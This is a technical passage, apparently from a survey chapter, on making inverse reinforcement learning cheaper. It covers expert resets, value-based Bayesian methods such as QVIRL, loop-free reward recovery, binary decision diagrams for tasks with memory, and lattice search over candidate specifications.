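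The buffer alone gives speedups of between 1.05 and 1.9, so much of the improvement comes from using the expert's next action. The speedup for Hopper is far above the others, so a factor of two or three is a more realistic expectation. The method did worse when the batches contained only transitions from the expert and none from the learner, probably because nothing then lowered the values of actions the expert never took.

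Wu and colleagues note that an algorithm may still explore even with expert data in its buffer. In the binary tree, the learner soon gives the leftmost path a high value, but an ordinary algorithm may still try every other path before it learns that they are worse. Their solution is pessimism, which gives low values to actions that are absent from the data. Algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, which learn from a fixed set of recordings, already do this to avoid relying on value estimates that the data cannot confirm. The data for the tree contains no moves to the right, so a pessimistic learner gives them very low values and goes left without exploring.

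Wu and colleagues use such an algorithm as the inner loop, and in each round they add the new policy's behaviour to the data so that the policy can learn to recover from small mistakes. On simulated robots, their method matched the expert with significantly less interaction than earlier methods. The algorithms that performed best on ordinary offline problems also tended to work best inside IRL.

Expert resets and pessimism are safer for imitation than for recovering a reward. Suppose the final reward still has a spurious bonus on a distant leaf. The learner never goes there, so the outer loop gets no evidence that would lead it to remove the bonus. The policy is unaffected, but a planner that later uses the reward in a different environment might go straight to that leaf. The guarantees from Swamy and colleagues are about the policy's performance and do not rule this out.

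### Searching over action values

Bayesian IRL requires even more planning. It estimates the posterior, a probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues trace the approach to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who used Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. This kind of sampler proposes small random changes to the reward and accepts or rejects each one so that it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability.

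To decide whether to accept a reward, the sampler needs the likelihood of the demonstrations. The usual model gives the expert's actions the probabilities

Pr(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b))

where the sum is over all actions b, and β is a rationality coefficient, like θ in the causal model. The action value Q*(s, a) is the best expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Computing Q* from a reward means solving the forward problem, so every proposed reward requires a planning run. On the 64-tile grid, 10,000 proposals with ten-step planning would take about 1.6 billion operations, and larger worlds need both more proposals and longer planning runs.

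The calculation is much easier in the other direction. If the learner already has the action values, it can rearrange Bellman's equation to get the reward in a single step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over b of Q*(s′, b)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and two moves, one dry and one through water, lead to the same tile, where the best action has value 9. If the dry move has value 8.1, its reward is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. If the wet move has value 4.1, its reward is −4. When γ is below 1, each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of optimal action values, and vice versa, so a search over values covers the same candidates as a search over rewards.

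ValueWalk, a sampler that Bajgar and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea. It proposes action values, computes their likelihood directly, and derives the reward from them to evaluate its prior probability. This removes the planning runs, but the sampler still needs many steps and scales poorly to large problems.

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues replaced the sampling as well. Their method, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), approximates the posterior with a Gaussian distribution over action values, which it fits by gradient descent. For each state and action, a neural network gives a mean, a standard deviation and a list of numbers that determines how strongly the value correlates with others. The correlations are needed because adding the same amount to all the values in a state doesn't change the likelihood, and because Bellman's equation links the values along a path.

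The maximum in Bellman's equation is a problem because the larger of two Gaussian quantities is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation from 1961 that takes the maximum over actions two at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The distribution over rewards is then Gaussian too. Training balances making the expert's actions probable against keeping this reward distribution close to the prior.

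Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random eight-by-eight grids, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. AVRIL, an earlier variational method, uses a single estimate of the action values instead of a distribution over them. In the table, a return of 0 is as good as random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

| Method | States whose true reward is inside the 90% interval | Return of the learned policy |
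|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

A well-calibrated method should have about 90 percent in the middle column. QVIRL does, and its policies are only slightly worse than those of the sampler it approximates. It also learned the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders from raw pixels, with 20 demonstrations for each game, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that gives no measure of uncertainty. These experiments show that a learner can skip the planning runs without losing much accuracy, but they don't measure how much time this saves.

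Swamy and colleagues object to value-based methods in general. Action values depend on the environment's dynamics as well as on the reward, so the learner uses data and computation to learn the dynamics, then has to remove them to extract the reward. This extra step can introduce errors.

The objection matters little on a grid with a known transition rule, where the extraction is exact. It matters more when the rule is unknown and QVIRL estimates the average over next states from a single observed transition. Suppose a move has a 90% chance of leading to a tile worth 9 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth −50. With γ at 0.9, the estimated reward is 5.3 too low if the robot reached the first tile and 47.8 too high if it reached the second. These errors cancel over many similar transitions, but a few demonstrations may not include enough of them. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions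 from other sources, such as trial runs of the learned policy, which brings back some interaction with the environment.

### Cheaper loops

Another option is to keep the loop but do less work in each round. Zeng and colleagues (2022) alternate one policy improvement step with one reward update, so they never fully optimise the policy for any one candidate reward. They proved that the process still converges at a known rate.

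Using single steps does not always make the whole process fast. In a comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, this method was the slowest of nine on all six tasks, taking 9.5 to 18.5 hours.

Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn more from each round instead. They solve the inner problem, then work out how the resulting policy would change if the reward changed slightly. This gives the hypergradient, the direction in which to adjust the reward so that its optimal policy fits the demonstrations better.

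Computing it normally requires a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for each policy parameter, which means 100 million entries for a policy with 10,000 parameters. Sevriukov and colleagues prove that, when the inner problem is solved exactly and the policy is flexible enough, this matrix is proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which can be estimated from the policy's action probabilities. They then compress it into a sketch, a much smaller matrix that preserves its main directions. For the same policy, a sketch with 64 rows would have 640,000 entries.

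The measured savings are modest. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, sketching made each round 1.29 times as fast as with the full matrix but saved no memory. On a larger control problem, it reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 1.31, but ran at 0.79 to 1.04 times the speed of the full matrix. One sketch size was slower than the full matrix in these measurements but 1.17 times as fast in a separate comparison in the paper, so small differences in speed are not very informative.

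After 24 hours of training on the larger problem, the single-step method of Zeng and colleagues produced a slightly better policy than sketching, with a return of −25.4 against −28.6 (the expert scored −23.2). Sketching ranked trajectories more accurately: its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.97, compared with 0.91 for the single-step method. Sketching may therefore be the better choice when the goal is to recover the reward itself. However, it still has to solve the inner problem in every round, so it does not address the exploration problem in the binary tree.

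### Removing the loop

Chen and colleagues eliminated the loop in September 2026 by extracting more information from the demonstrations at the start. They first train a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces an action by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. To do this, the network must learn which direction to move any action to make it more like the expert's.

In the maximum entropy model, that direction also contains information about action values. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/ε), where ε measures how random the expert is, so

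slope of log π(a | s) = slope of Q(s, a) / ε

Both slopes are taken with respect to the action. Suppose a driver usually steers at 10 degrees on a certain bend. If the diffusion policy starts at 14 degrees, it moves the angle back towards 10, so the action value must fall between 10 and 14. The loop-free method (LFIRL) uses this in three stages:

1. It fits a function for the action values whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and requires each expert action to score somewhat higher than slightly altered versions of it. It then computes the value of each state.
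2. It estimates a correction for each state. The slopes show that 10 degrees is better than 14 on this bend but not whether being on the bend is good or bad, so any constant could be added to all the values there.
3. It reads the reward off Bellman's equation and trains a network to reproduce it.

Each stage runs once, using the fixed results of the previous one. The table compares the running time, including diffusion policy training, with that of the fastest competing method on each task.

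| Task | Fastest rival (hours) | LFIRL (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 0.43 | 3.2 |
| Medium maze | 2.65 | 1.07 | 2.5 |
| Large maze | 3.05 | 1.80 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 3.33 | 1.87 | 1.8 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 1.57 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 3.79 | 1.71 | 2.2 |

If a trained diffusion policy is already available, the speedup is 2.1 to 4.9 times. The rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true reward, compared with 0.69 for the next best method.

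The second stage is the weak point in principle, because the demonstrations do not determine the correction. LFIRL uses one that keeps the implied rewards small and sets the values to zero in states where the episode is over, so part of the recovered reward reflects this choice. In the experiments, leaving out the correction made the results worse on every task, so the choice seems reasonable there. LFIRL also did worse with fewer demonstrations, because it learns the values from the neighbourhood of expert actions. Since it needs slopes with respect to the action, it suits continuous actions such as steering angles and joint movements, but not a choice between four compass moves.

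For linear systems with quadratic costs, the class that Kalman studied, a single convex program can replace the loop. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, consider a system whose next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state and u the control. The expert's control is u = Kx for some matrix K, which the learner can estimate from recorded states and controls. The unknowns are Q, the matrix of costs on the state, and P, which gives the total future cost xᵀPx. With R as a chosen matrix of costs on the control, and F = A + BK, the expert's control is optimal if

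- P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀPF
- (R + BᵀPB)K = −BᵀPA

Once K and F are known, both conditions are linear in P and Q, just as Ng and Russell's constraints are linear in the reward. Requiring P to be positive definite and Q to have no negative eigenvalues gives a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Another version replaces A and B with data from the system.

Nguyen and Dao tested these convex programs on a model of a power system with three state variables. The programs took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds and an earlier iterative method took 0.35 to 0.50 seconds, so they were not clearly faster. They were more accurate when given an exact estimate of the expert's control law: the iterative method recovered that law with an error of 0.74, while the programs' errors were at most about a millionth. When the estimate was very poor, the programs that required an exact match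 had no solution, but the relaxed versions still worked.

Some stable control laws are not optimal for any standard quadratic cost. Nguyen and Dao give an example with two variables in which the control acts only on the first but responds only to the second. If the first variable mattered, an optimal controller would respond to it too, and if it didn't matter, there would be no reason to use any control. They add a cost term that combines state and control, and prove that every stable law is then optimal for some cost. Finding such a cost is therefore no longer evidence that the expert was optimising anything.

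When the problem is less simple, the loop of solving a forward problem for each candidate cost returns. To find one cost that works well across many randomly altered versions of the system, Nguyen and Dao used up to 7,000 rounds of gradient descent with 526 altered systems in each. That is up to 3.7 million forward problems, although each one is small.

### Route learning in Google Maps

Road networks have a different advantage, because very fast algorithms already exist for finding the best route. The Google Maps model from the background section depends on them. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a problem with hundreds of millions of states and demonstrations, far more than the 300,000 states in Ziebart and colleagues' study of taxi drivers.

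Older IRL methods used one of two kinds of planning. A deterministic planner finds only the best route, which takes little computation, but real drivers often take other routes. A stochastic policy gives every alternative a probability and models such drivers better, but it takes a lot of computation. The new method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, includes several of the older methods as special cases. Its planning horizon controls the balance between the two kinds of planning, so designers can use as much of the slower stochastic planning as is worthwhile.

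Other savings come from compressing the road graph, dividing the map into regions that computers can process in parallel, and starting iterative calculations from better values. The resulting policy improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent worldwide. This result depends on features of road maps that many other environments lack, including a known transition rule and moves that almost always succeed.

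### Histories in place of states

These shortcuts only partly apply to specifications. Expert resets could help a robot learn to satisfy a candidate specification, provided that each reset restores the robot's position and the relevant past, such as whether it is wet. But scoring the specification also requires the values of the moves that the robot did not choose. On the slippery grid with ten time steps, the three first moves it did not choose lead to three quarters of the tree's billion leaves.

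Searching over action values is no easier. The learner would need a value for each action after every possible history, and an arbitrary set of values would give each complete trace its own reward. A specification allows only two different rewards, so the learner would have to restrict itself to the few sets of values that produce only two. Finding those sets is as hard as searching through the specifications. Both difficulties come from treating every history as a separate state, even when the differences between histories don't matter to the task.

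## Compressing history with monitors and decision diagrams

The drying rule depends on whether the robot is wet when it recharges, not on how long ago it stepped into water. A planner that treats every history as a separate state keeps such irrelevant differences, which is why the ten-step tree for the slippery grid has over a billion leaves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia showed how to compute the same soft Bellman values from a much smaller graph if the specification needs little memory.

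### Histories with the same future

They begin by "unrolling" the environment into the tree of all possible histories. An agent node in this tree, where the robot picks an action, takes the soft maximum of the values below it. A chance node, where the environment picks an outcome, takes their average, weighted by probability. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two operations, but its equations have them this way round.)

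Much of this tree is repetition. Suppose two histories of the same length end on the same tile and leave the monitor, the automaton that tracks the parts of the history that matter to the specification, in the same state. The robot then has the same moves available, with the same chances of success, and each continuation gets the same verdict. The two subtrees are identical, so one computation is enough for both. For the full task on the grid, five monitor states are enough: one for "already failed", and four for the combinations of wet or dry with recharged or not. With 64 tiles and 5 monitor states, the billion histories at step ten fall into at most 64 × 5 = 320 groups.

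Two simplifications remove the repetition. The first merges identical subtrees, so that several branches lead to one shared node. The second deletes any node whose branches all lead to the same node, since the choice there has no effect. If every node tests a single bit, repeating these simplifications until neither applies produces a reduced ordered binary decision diagram (BDD), a data structure Bryant described in 1986.

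### A two-step example

Suppose a world has two tiles, one plain and one with a charger, and a robot starts on the plain one. At each of two steps, it can stay or try to move to the other tile, and an attempted move works with probability 1/2. The task is to visit the charger at least once. Checking whether the robot has done this requires memory, because a robot that moves successfully twice ends on the same plain tile as one that never moved, but only the first has completed the task.

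Each step consists of an action and a coin flip that decides whether a move would work. The full tree has 2⁴ = 16 leaves and 15 nodes above them. Three of the four subtrees after the first step are identical, because a robot that stayed, whatever the coin showed, is in the same position as one that tried to move and failed. In the fourth subtree, the robot has already reached the charger, so all the leaves are successes. The two simplifications leave four nodes:

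- First action: "stay" leads to the second action, and "move" leads to the first coin.
- First coin: if the move works, the result is success. Otherwise the second action comes next.
- Second action: "stay" leads to failure, and "move" leads to the second coin.
- Second coin: the result is success if the move works and failure if it doesn't.

The planner computes the values from the bottom up. The table uses a rationality coefficient of θ = 2 ln 7, or about 3.89, because it gives round numbers.

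| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Second coin | Average of θ and 0 | ln 7 = 1.95 |
| Second action | Soft maximum of ln 7 (move) and 0 (stay) | ln 8 = 2.08 |
| First coin | Average of θ + ln 2 (works) and ln 8 (fails) | ln 28 = 3.33 |
| First action | Soft maximum of ln 28 (move) and ln 8 (stay) | ln 36 = 3.58 |

The robot first tries to move with probability 28/36, or 78 percent. If it still needs to recharge, it tries again with probability 7/8.

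The ln 2 in the third row corrects for a deleted node. A robot that reaches the charger at once still has a second action to choose, although the choice no longer matters. In the full tree, the node for this choice takes the soft maximum of θ and θ, which is ln(e^θ + e^θ) = θ + ln 2. In general, a branch that skips k of the agent's bits adds k ln 2 to the value. Skipped coins need no correction, because averaging two equal values leaves the value unchanged.

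Without the correction, the robot would try to move first only 71 percent of the time, because the model would undervalue the freedom that comes with finishing early. The effect may be small in practice, since Vazquez-Chanlatte repeated the thesis's experiments on learning and teaching tasks without the correction and found no qualitative difference.

The same four nodes also give the success rate, which is 21/32, or 66 percent, at this θ. Suppose the demonstrator succeeds 70 percent of the time. The learner has to find the θ that gives this rate, and it needs an upper limit before it can start a binary search. For a related planning problem, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation*, start at 1 and double the coefficient until it overshoots. Here 1, 2 and 4 are too low, and 8 is too high because it gives a success rate of 72 percent. Repeatedly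 halving the interval between 4 and 8 then leads to a θ of about 5.89. Each trial changes only the numbers at the nodes, so the learner builds the diagram only once.

To score a demonstration, the learner follows it through the diagram. Suppose the robot tries to move, fails, tries again and reaches the charger. At θ = 2 ln 7, this demonstration has probability 7/9 × 1/2 × 7/8 × 1/2 = 0.17 under the task, which is 2.7 times its probability of 1/16 under random actions.

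The diagram also gives q, the random satisfaction rate used in the older closed form. Taking an ordinary average at every node gives 1/2, 1/4, 5/8 and 7/16 from the bottom up, so a robot acting at random succeeds 7/16 of the time.

### Building the diagram without the tree

Building the tree and then compressing it would save nothing, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead express each action and chance outcome in bits. Choosing one of four actions takes two bits. A slip with probability 1/32 takes five more, each a fair coin flip, and the slip happens when all five land tails. A ten-step episode therefore takes 70 bits, seven per step, and the specification becomes a function that takes those 70 bits and returns "success" or "failure".

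Splitting an action into two bits doesn't affect the values, because the soft maximum of four numbers equals the soft maximum of two soft maxima, each over one pair. Averages over fair coin flips split in the same way. If the number of actions isn't a power of two, some combinations of bits don't correspond to any action. The diagram then has a third kind of leaf, "invalid", and the planner ignores branches that lead to it.

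The program represents the rules of movement as small diagrams, one for each bit of the next state, and represents the monitor similarly. It composes these diagrams one time step at a time, simplifying as it goes. Standard BDD software can substitute one diagram into another in time polynomial in their sizes, so the program never has to build the full tree.

The order in which a BDD tests its bits affects its size, so users normally choose the order that gives the smallest diagram. For example, Vazquez-Chanlatte shows that "(x₂ and x₃) or x₄" takes three nodes if the diagram tests x₄ first, then x₃, then x₂, while "(x₂ and x₄) or x₃" takes four in the same order. Here, however, the order has to follow time, with each action before the coins that determine its outcome. A diagram that tested the coins first would describe an agent that knew in advance when it was going to slip, which is the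 error that causal entropy is meant to prevent.

A demonstration records actions and tiles but not coin flips, so for every recorded move the learner uses a satisfiability solver to find coin values that would have produced it. In the experiment with six demonstrations, a slip always moved the robot left, so a robot that tried to go left and did so may or may not have slipped. The learner can assume either, because both lead to the same tile and therefore to the same place in the diagram. Even trying all 32 combinations of five coins for each of the 60 recorded moves would take only 1,920 checks.

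### How large the diagram can get

At any point in the diagram, the only information from earlier bits that can matter is the current state of the environment, the state of the monitor, and whatever part of the current action and coin flips has already been read. Each combination needs at most one node per bit. This gives Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia their bound:

number of nodes ≤ τ · (log₂|A| + q) · 2^q · |A| · |S| · |S_φ|

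In this formula, τ is the horizon, |A| the number of actions, |S| the number of environment states, |S_φ| the number of monitor states, and q the number of coins per step (not the random satisfaction rate). The bound grows linearly with the horizon, whereas going from 10 steps to 20 in the tree multiplies the number of leaves by a billion.

The running time for one candidate is at most on the order of

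|X| · log(1/ε) · (a polynomial in τ, |S|, |S_φ|, |A| and 2^q)

where |X| is the number of demonstrations and ε the tolerance of the binary search. The polynomial covers building the diagram, which can take more than linear time even though the finished diagram grows linearly.

For the full task on the grid, the bound is about 2.9 million nodes, but the diagram had 577. The next table shows the sizes and build times for all eight candidates in the experiment with six demonstrations. Its last two columns compare each diagram with an explicit table that has an entry for every combination of time step, tile, action and monitor state, using the smallest monitor that can track each rule. The explicit table has 10 × 64 × 4 = 2,560 entries for each monitor state.

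| Candidate | Diagram nodes | Build time (seconds) | Monitor states | Entries in explicit table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trace | 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 2,560 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | 1.5 | 2 | 5,120 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 1.2 | 2 | 5,120 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | 1.6 | 3 | 7,680 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 1.9 | 3 | 7,680 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | 1.5 | 3 | 7,680 |
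| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 1,842 | 2.0 | 5 | 12,800 |
| All three | 577 | 1.6 | 5 | 12,800 |

Adding requirements can make the diagram smaller. The full task needs less than a third as many nodes as "avoid lava" alone, even though joining two diagrams with "and" can multiply their sizes in the worst case. The diagram probably shrinks because a more demanding task rules out more histories early, and those all lead straight to the failure leaf.

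Building diagrams for 930 candidates at 1.6 seconds each would take about 25 minutes. For ten steps, this is no faster than a single pass over all 930 trees, which would take 17 minutes on the imaginary computer that handles a billion leaves per second. Diagrams save time on longer episodes. If doubling the horizon quadrupled the build time, the diagrams for 20 steps would take less than two hours, while the trees would take 34,000 years.

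### Is the diagram necessary?

If the monitor is known, a programmer can combine it with the environment directly, add the time step to the state, and solve the soft Bellman equations on the result. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia acknowledge that this ordinary product construction also grows linearly with the horizon. They argue that it takes much more space in practice than a BDD, which can skip time steps where nothing matters and automatically merges situations that are equivalent for the task.

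The reply is correct about space, but the saving in the table is only a factor of 3 to 22, excluding the trivial candidate. The diagram may not save time on a problem this small. One pass over the explicit table for the full task would take 12,800 × 2 = 25,600 operations, which a computer can do in far less than the 1.6 seconds needed to build the diagram. Both methods avoid exponential growth because the monitor is small.

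The diagram also removes the need to find the smallest monitor. Suppose a programmer writes separate monitors for the three parts of the task, with two, two and three states. Their product has 12 states, although five would be enough, and the explicit table grows to 30,720 entries. The diagram still has 577 nodes, because a function has only one reduced diagram for a given order of bits. For the same reason, a learner can tell immediately when two differently worded candidates accept the same traces, and needs to score only one.

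Later evidence suggests that the choice depends on the environment. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges et al., 2021) tested the same kind of encoding on random processes without an agent. In one example, workers at several factories go on strike and return to work with different probabilities, and the task is to calculate the probability that all the factories will be on strike at once within a given number of days. Existing tools could not handle more than 15 factories. With ten, a standard compressed table of transition probabilities had 1.9 million nodes, because almost every combination of factories had its own probability. A diagram of paths tests one factory at a time, so n factories require about 4n different probabilities instead of 2ⁿ. The diagram handled systems with ten times as many states, but was not competitive on three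 standard benchmarks.

A single robot on a grid has little of this structure, but a world with many loosely connected parts, such as a warehouse with dozens of doors that open and close independently, might have much more.

These diagrams can save a lot of space even when only two objects move. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used them in their 2021 work on control improvisation to plan varied routes for a delivery drone that had to visit four houses and avoid another drone. For horizons from 6 to 18, the size of the graph grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, and the running time in proportion to the size. In one case with an eight-by-eight grid, the final graph had 6,861 nodes. The paper puts the explicit version at about 37,000, but the factors it lists multiply to 4.7 million, so the saving was much greater than the paper's figure suggests. The program derived the final graph from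 a larger BDD with 505,100 nodes.

### Tasks that need too much memory

The running time is polynomial in |S_φ|, but |S_φ| can itself be exponential in the episode length. In the worst case, the smallest monitor is the unrolled tree. If the robot has to repeat the first half of its route in the second half, for example, the monitor must distinguish every possible first half. That is 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of moves for a ten-step episode and over a million for a twenty-step one. No encoding can avoid this, because each first half requires a different second half.

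Less artificial tasks can also require very large monitors. To visit k places in any order, a robot must remember which ones it has already visited, so the monitor needs at least 2ᵏ states. That minimum is 16 states for four places and more than a billion for thirty.

The length of a task's description does not reliably indicate how much memory the task requires. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mention toggling a light switch an even number of times. A two-state monitor can track this task, even though no formula in the usual temporal logic for finite traces can express it.

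Most specifications, in the sense of arbitrary sets of traces, have enormous diagrams, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n bits and far fewer small diagrams. The hardness results for counting and satisfiability still apply. Once a formula's diagram exists, checking whether the formula has a solution takes a single step, so building the diagram must sometimes take more than polynomial time unless P = NP. The method works because the tasks people set for robots tend to need little memory, though no theorem guarantees this.

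The environment must also have finitely many states and actions, and each fair coin used per step to model randomness doubles one factor in the bound. Five coins can represent a slip probability of 1/32 exactly, but fair coins can only approximate a success probability of 0.9. Ten coins give 922/1,024, or about 0.9004, and raise that factor from 32 to 1,024. Vazquez-Chanlatte reduces this problem by letting each coin have its own bias, so a single coin can represent the slip. For the full task on the grid, this lowers the bound from 2.9 million nodes to 76,800.

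The diagram can easily represent episodes of varying length. An extra random event at each step decides whether the episode ends, and once it ends, the diagram skips the remaining bits. If the chance of ending is 10 percent per step, a horizon of 44 steps covers 99 percent of episodes.

### Later planners for tasks with memory

Much of the later work on inferring rewards with memory uses the ordinary product construction. Shehab and colleagues define the demonstrator's policy on pairs of environment state and reward machine state, with no decision diagram. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, also infer reward machines, and add history to the demonstrations so that Bayesian IRL can use them. They search for the most probable machine with modified simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts worse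 candidates to escape dead ends. Their method compared favourably with one that learns only yes-or-no rewards.

Convex optimisation is another way to plan. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) uses it to find the policy with the least predictable paths among the policies that satisfy a temporal-logic constraint. This method maximises the entropy of whole paths, so its policy can differ from the causal model's when actions have random outcomes.

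Robots with continuous movements need approximations because they can carry out even a single plan in infinitely many ways. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) compares the demonstration with a finite sample. For each candidate task, a planner proposes several high-level plans that would accomplish it, including some that the demonstrator did not use. The program then generates several detailed movements for each plan, checks which are valid and computes their costs. The result depends on which plans the planner proposes, whereas a decision diagram accounts for every possible trace.

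All these methods need new planning for each new task. Yalcinkaya and colleagues instead train one policy that takes the task as an input, expressed as one or more automata. A neural network converts the automata from graphs into a list of numbers, which the policy uses together with its observation of the environment. Training the network is difficult because a robot acting at random rarely completes a task and so rarely gets a reward. They therefore train the network first on simple sequences in which the robot must reach one thing while avoiding others, since every path through an automaton breaks down into such steps. The trained policy could then carry out kinds of tasks that were not in its training.

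Their approach also avoids some of the growth in memory. Combining ten four-state automata into a single monitor can take 4¹⁰ (about a million) states, but the network processes the automata separately, which takes only 40 states in total. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a guarantee that the summaries keep enough information about the task for the policy to be optimal.

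A learner could use such a policy to evaluate many candidate specifications without building a diagram for each one or knowing the transition probabilities. But Yalcinkaya and colleagues train their policy to maximise the probability of success. The likelihood of a demonstration depends on how often an imperfect agent would choose each action, so the training would also have to reward randomness. Vazquez-Chanlatte proposes training neural networks in this way as future work.

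## Using logical order to skip candidates

Decision diagrams reduce the work for each candidate, but the learner still has to evaluate every candidate. Logical relations between candidates can let it skip some of them. For example, every trace that satisfies "avoid lava and recharge" also satisfies "recharge", so the first specification implies the second. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used such relations to find the best of their 930 candidates while doing the computationally demanding part of the scoring for fewer than a fifth of them.

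### Why the smaller specification scores higher

In the older maximum entropy model, a candidate's score depends on the fraction p of demonstrations that satisfy it and on its random satisfaction rate q. The learner can find p easily by checking each demonstration against the candidate. Computing q is #P-complete in general, so a good search computes q as rarely as possible.

Suppose specification A is a subset of specification B, and both accept the same demonstrations. Then A scores at least as high as B, for three reasons:

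1. Both have the same p.
2. Whenever a robot acting at random satisfies A, it also satisfies B, so A's q is no larger than B's.
3. For a fixed p, the score never rises as q rises. The derivative of p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative while q is below p. The score reaches zero at q = p and stays there, because the model rejects any candidate that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random robot would.

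The learner can therefore ignore B without computing its q. (The inequality printed in the paper's Lemma 2 points the other way, but the proof and the theorem that follows it use the right direction.)

Suppose that six of nine demonstrations satisfy each of four nested specifications, whose q values are 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Their scores are 12.4, 4.6, 1.3 and 0. The larger specifications only add traces that no demonstrator produced.

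### When the candidates form a chain

The simplest case is a chain, where each candidate is a subset of the next. Suppose the candidates are "reach a charger within k steps", for k from 1 to 1,000, and five demonstrations reach a charger after 212, 230, 236, 251 and 300 steps. "Within 240 steps" accepts the same three demonstrations as "within 236 steps" but is easier to satisfy by chance, so it cannot score higher. By the same reasoning, only five of the 1,000 candidates can have the highest score, one for each arrival time.

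The number of accepted demonstrations never falls along a chain, so the learner can use binary search to find the smallest candidate that accepts one demonstration, then the smallest that accepts two, and so on. Each search takes about ten steps here. The learner counts accepted demonstrations about 50 times and computes q five times instead of 1,000.

For n candidates and m demonstrations, the running time is

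O( m · (T_data · ln n + T_rand) )

where T_data is the time to count the demonstrations that one candidate accepts and T_rand is the time to compute one value of q.

### When the candidates form a lattice

Most classes are not chains, because they contain pairs such as "avoid lava" and "recharge", where neither specification implies the other. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange such classes in a lattice, a graph with an arrow from each candidate to the next larger ones it implies. The empty specification, which no trace satisfies, is at the bottom, and the specification that accepts every trace is at the top.

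The algorithm starts at the bottom of the graph and searches breadth first, visiting all the candidates one arrow away, then those two arrows away, and so on. At each candidate, it counts the accepted demonstrations. If a direct predecessor accepts the same number, the algorithm skips the candidate. Otherwise it computes q and keeps the candidate if its score is the best so far. Comparing counts is enough because a candidate accepts every demonstration that its predecessors accept, so if the counts are equal, the demonstrations are the same.

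The next table shows a run on a six-node lattice. Of ten demonstrations, eight avoid lava and recharge, one touches lava and then recharges, and one touches lava and never recharges.

| Candidate | Direct predecessors | Demonstrations accepted | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | None | 0 | Start | 0 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | No trace | 8 | Compute q = 0.05 | 19.1 |
| Avoid lava | Avoid lava and recharge | 8 | Skip | – |
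| Recharge | Avoid lava and recharge | 9 | Compute q = 0.4 | 5.5 |
| Avoid lava or recharge | Avoid lava; recharge | 9 | Skip | – |
| Every trace | Avoid lava or recharge | 10 | Compute q = 1 | 0 |

The learner can rule out the candidate without computing exactly how often a random robot avoids lava, because it is enough that the rate is at least 0.05.

Skipping candidates never loses the best score, because each skipped candidate has a predecessor that scores at least as high. If the algorithm skipped that predecessor too, then the predecessor has one of its own with the same total. Following these predecessors back leads to a candidate that the algorithm has scored.

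The running time is

O( E + T_data · V + T_rand · B · m )

where V is the number of candidates, E the number of arrows, and B the size of the largest anti-chain, a set of candidates with no known implication between any two of them. The last term follows from the skipping rule. If one candidate implies another and both accept the same number of demonstrations, the algorithm skips the larger one. The candidates it scores at any given total therefore form an anti-chain, and there are at most m totals above zero.

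### The experiment with 930 candidates

In 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the lattice algorithm on the 930 candidates and five demonstrations from the background section. Each candidate puts "always" or "at least once" before either a simple condition or an "if … then" statement about two simple conditions. A simple condition is a colour or its negation, or two of these joined by "and" or "since". There are 37,264 ways to fill in this pattern. The paper reports 930 specifications after removing those that no trace can satisfy, so many of the others were presumably reworded duplicates.

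A satisfiability solver worked out which candidates imply which. This can be slow, with up to 864,000 ordered pairs to compare, but the comparisons can run in parallel. The resulting graph doesn't depend on how the robot moves, so it can be reused as long as the colours stay the same. Standard identities of temporal logic would have given most of the implications without a solver.

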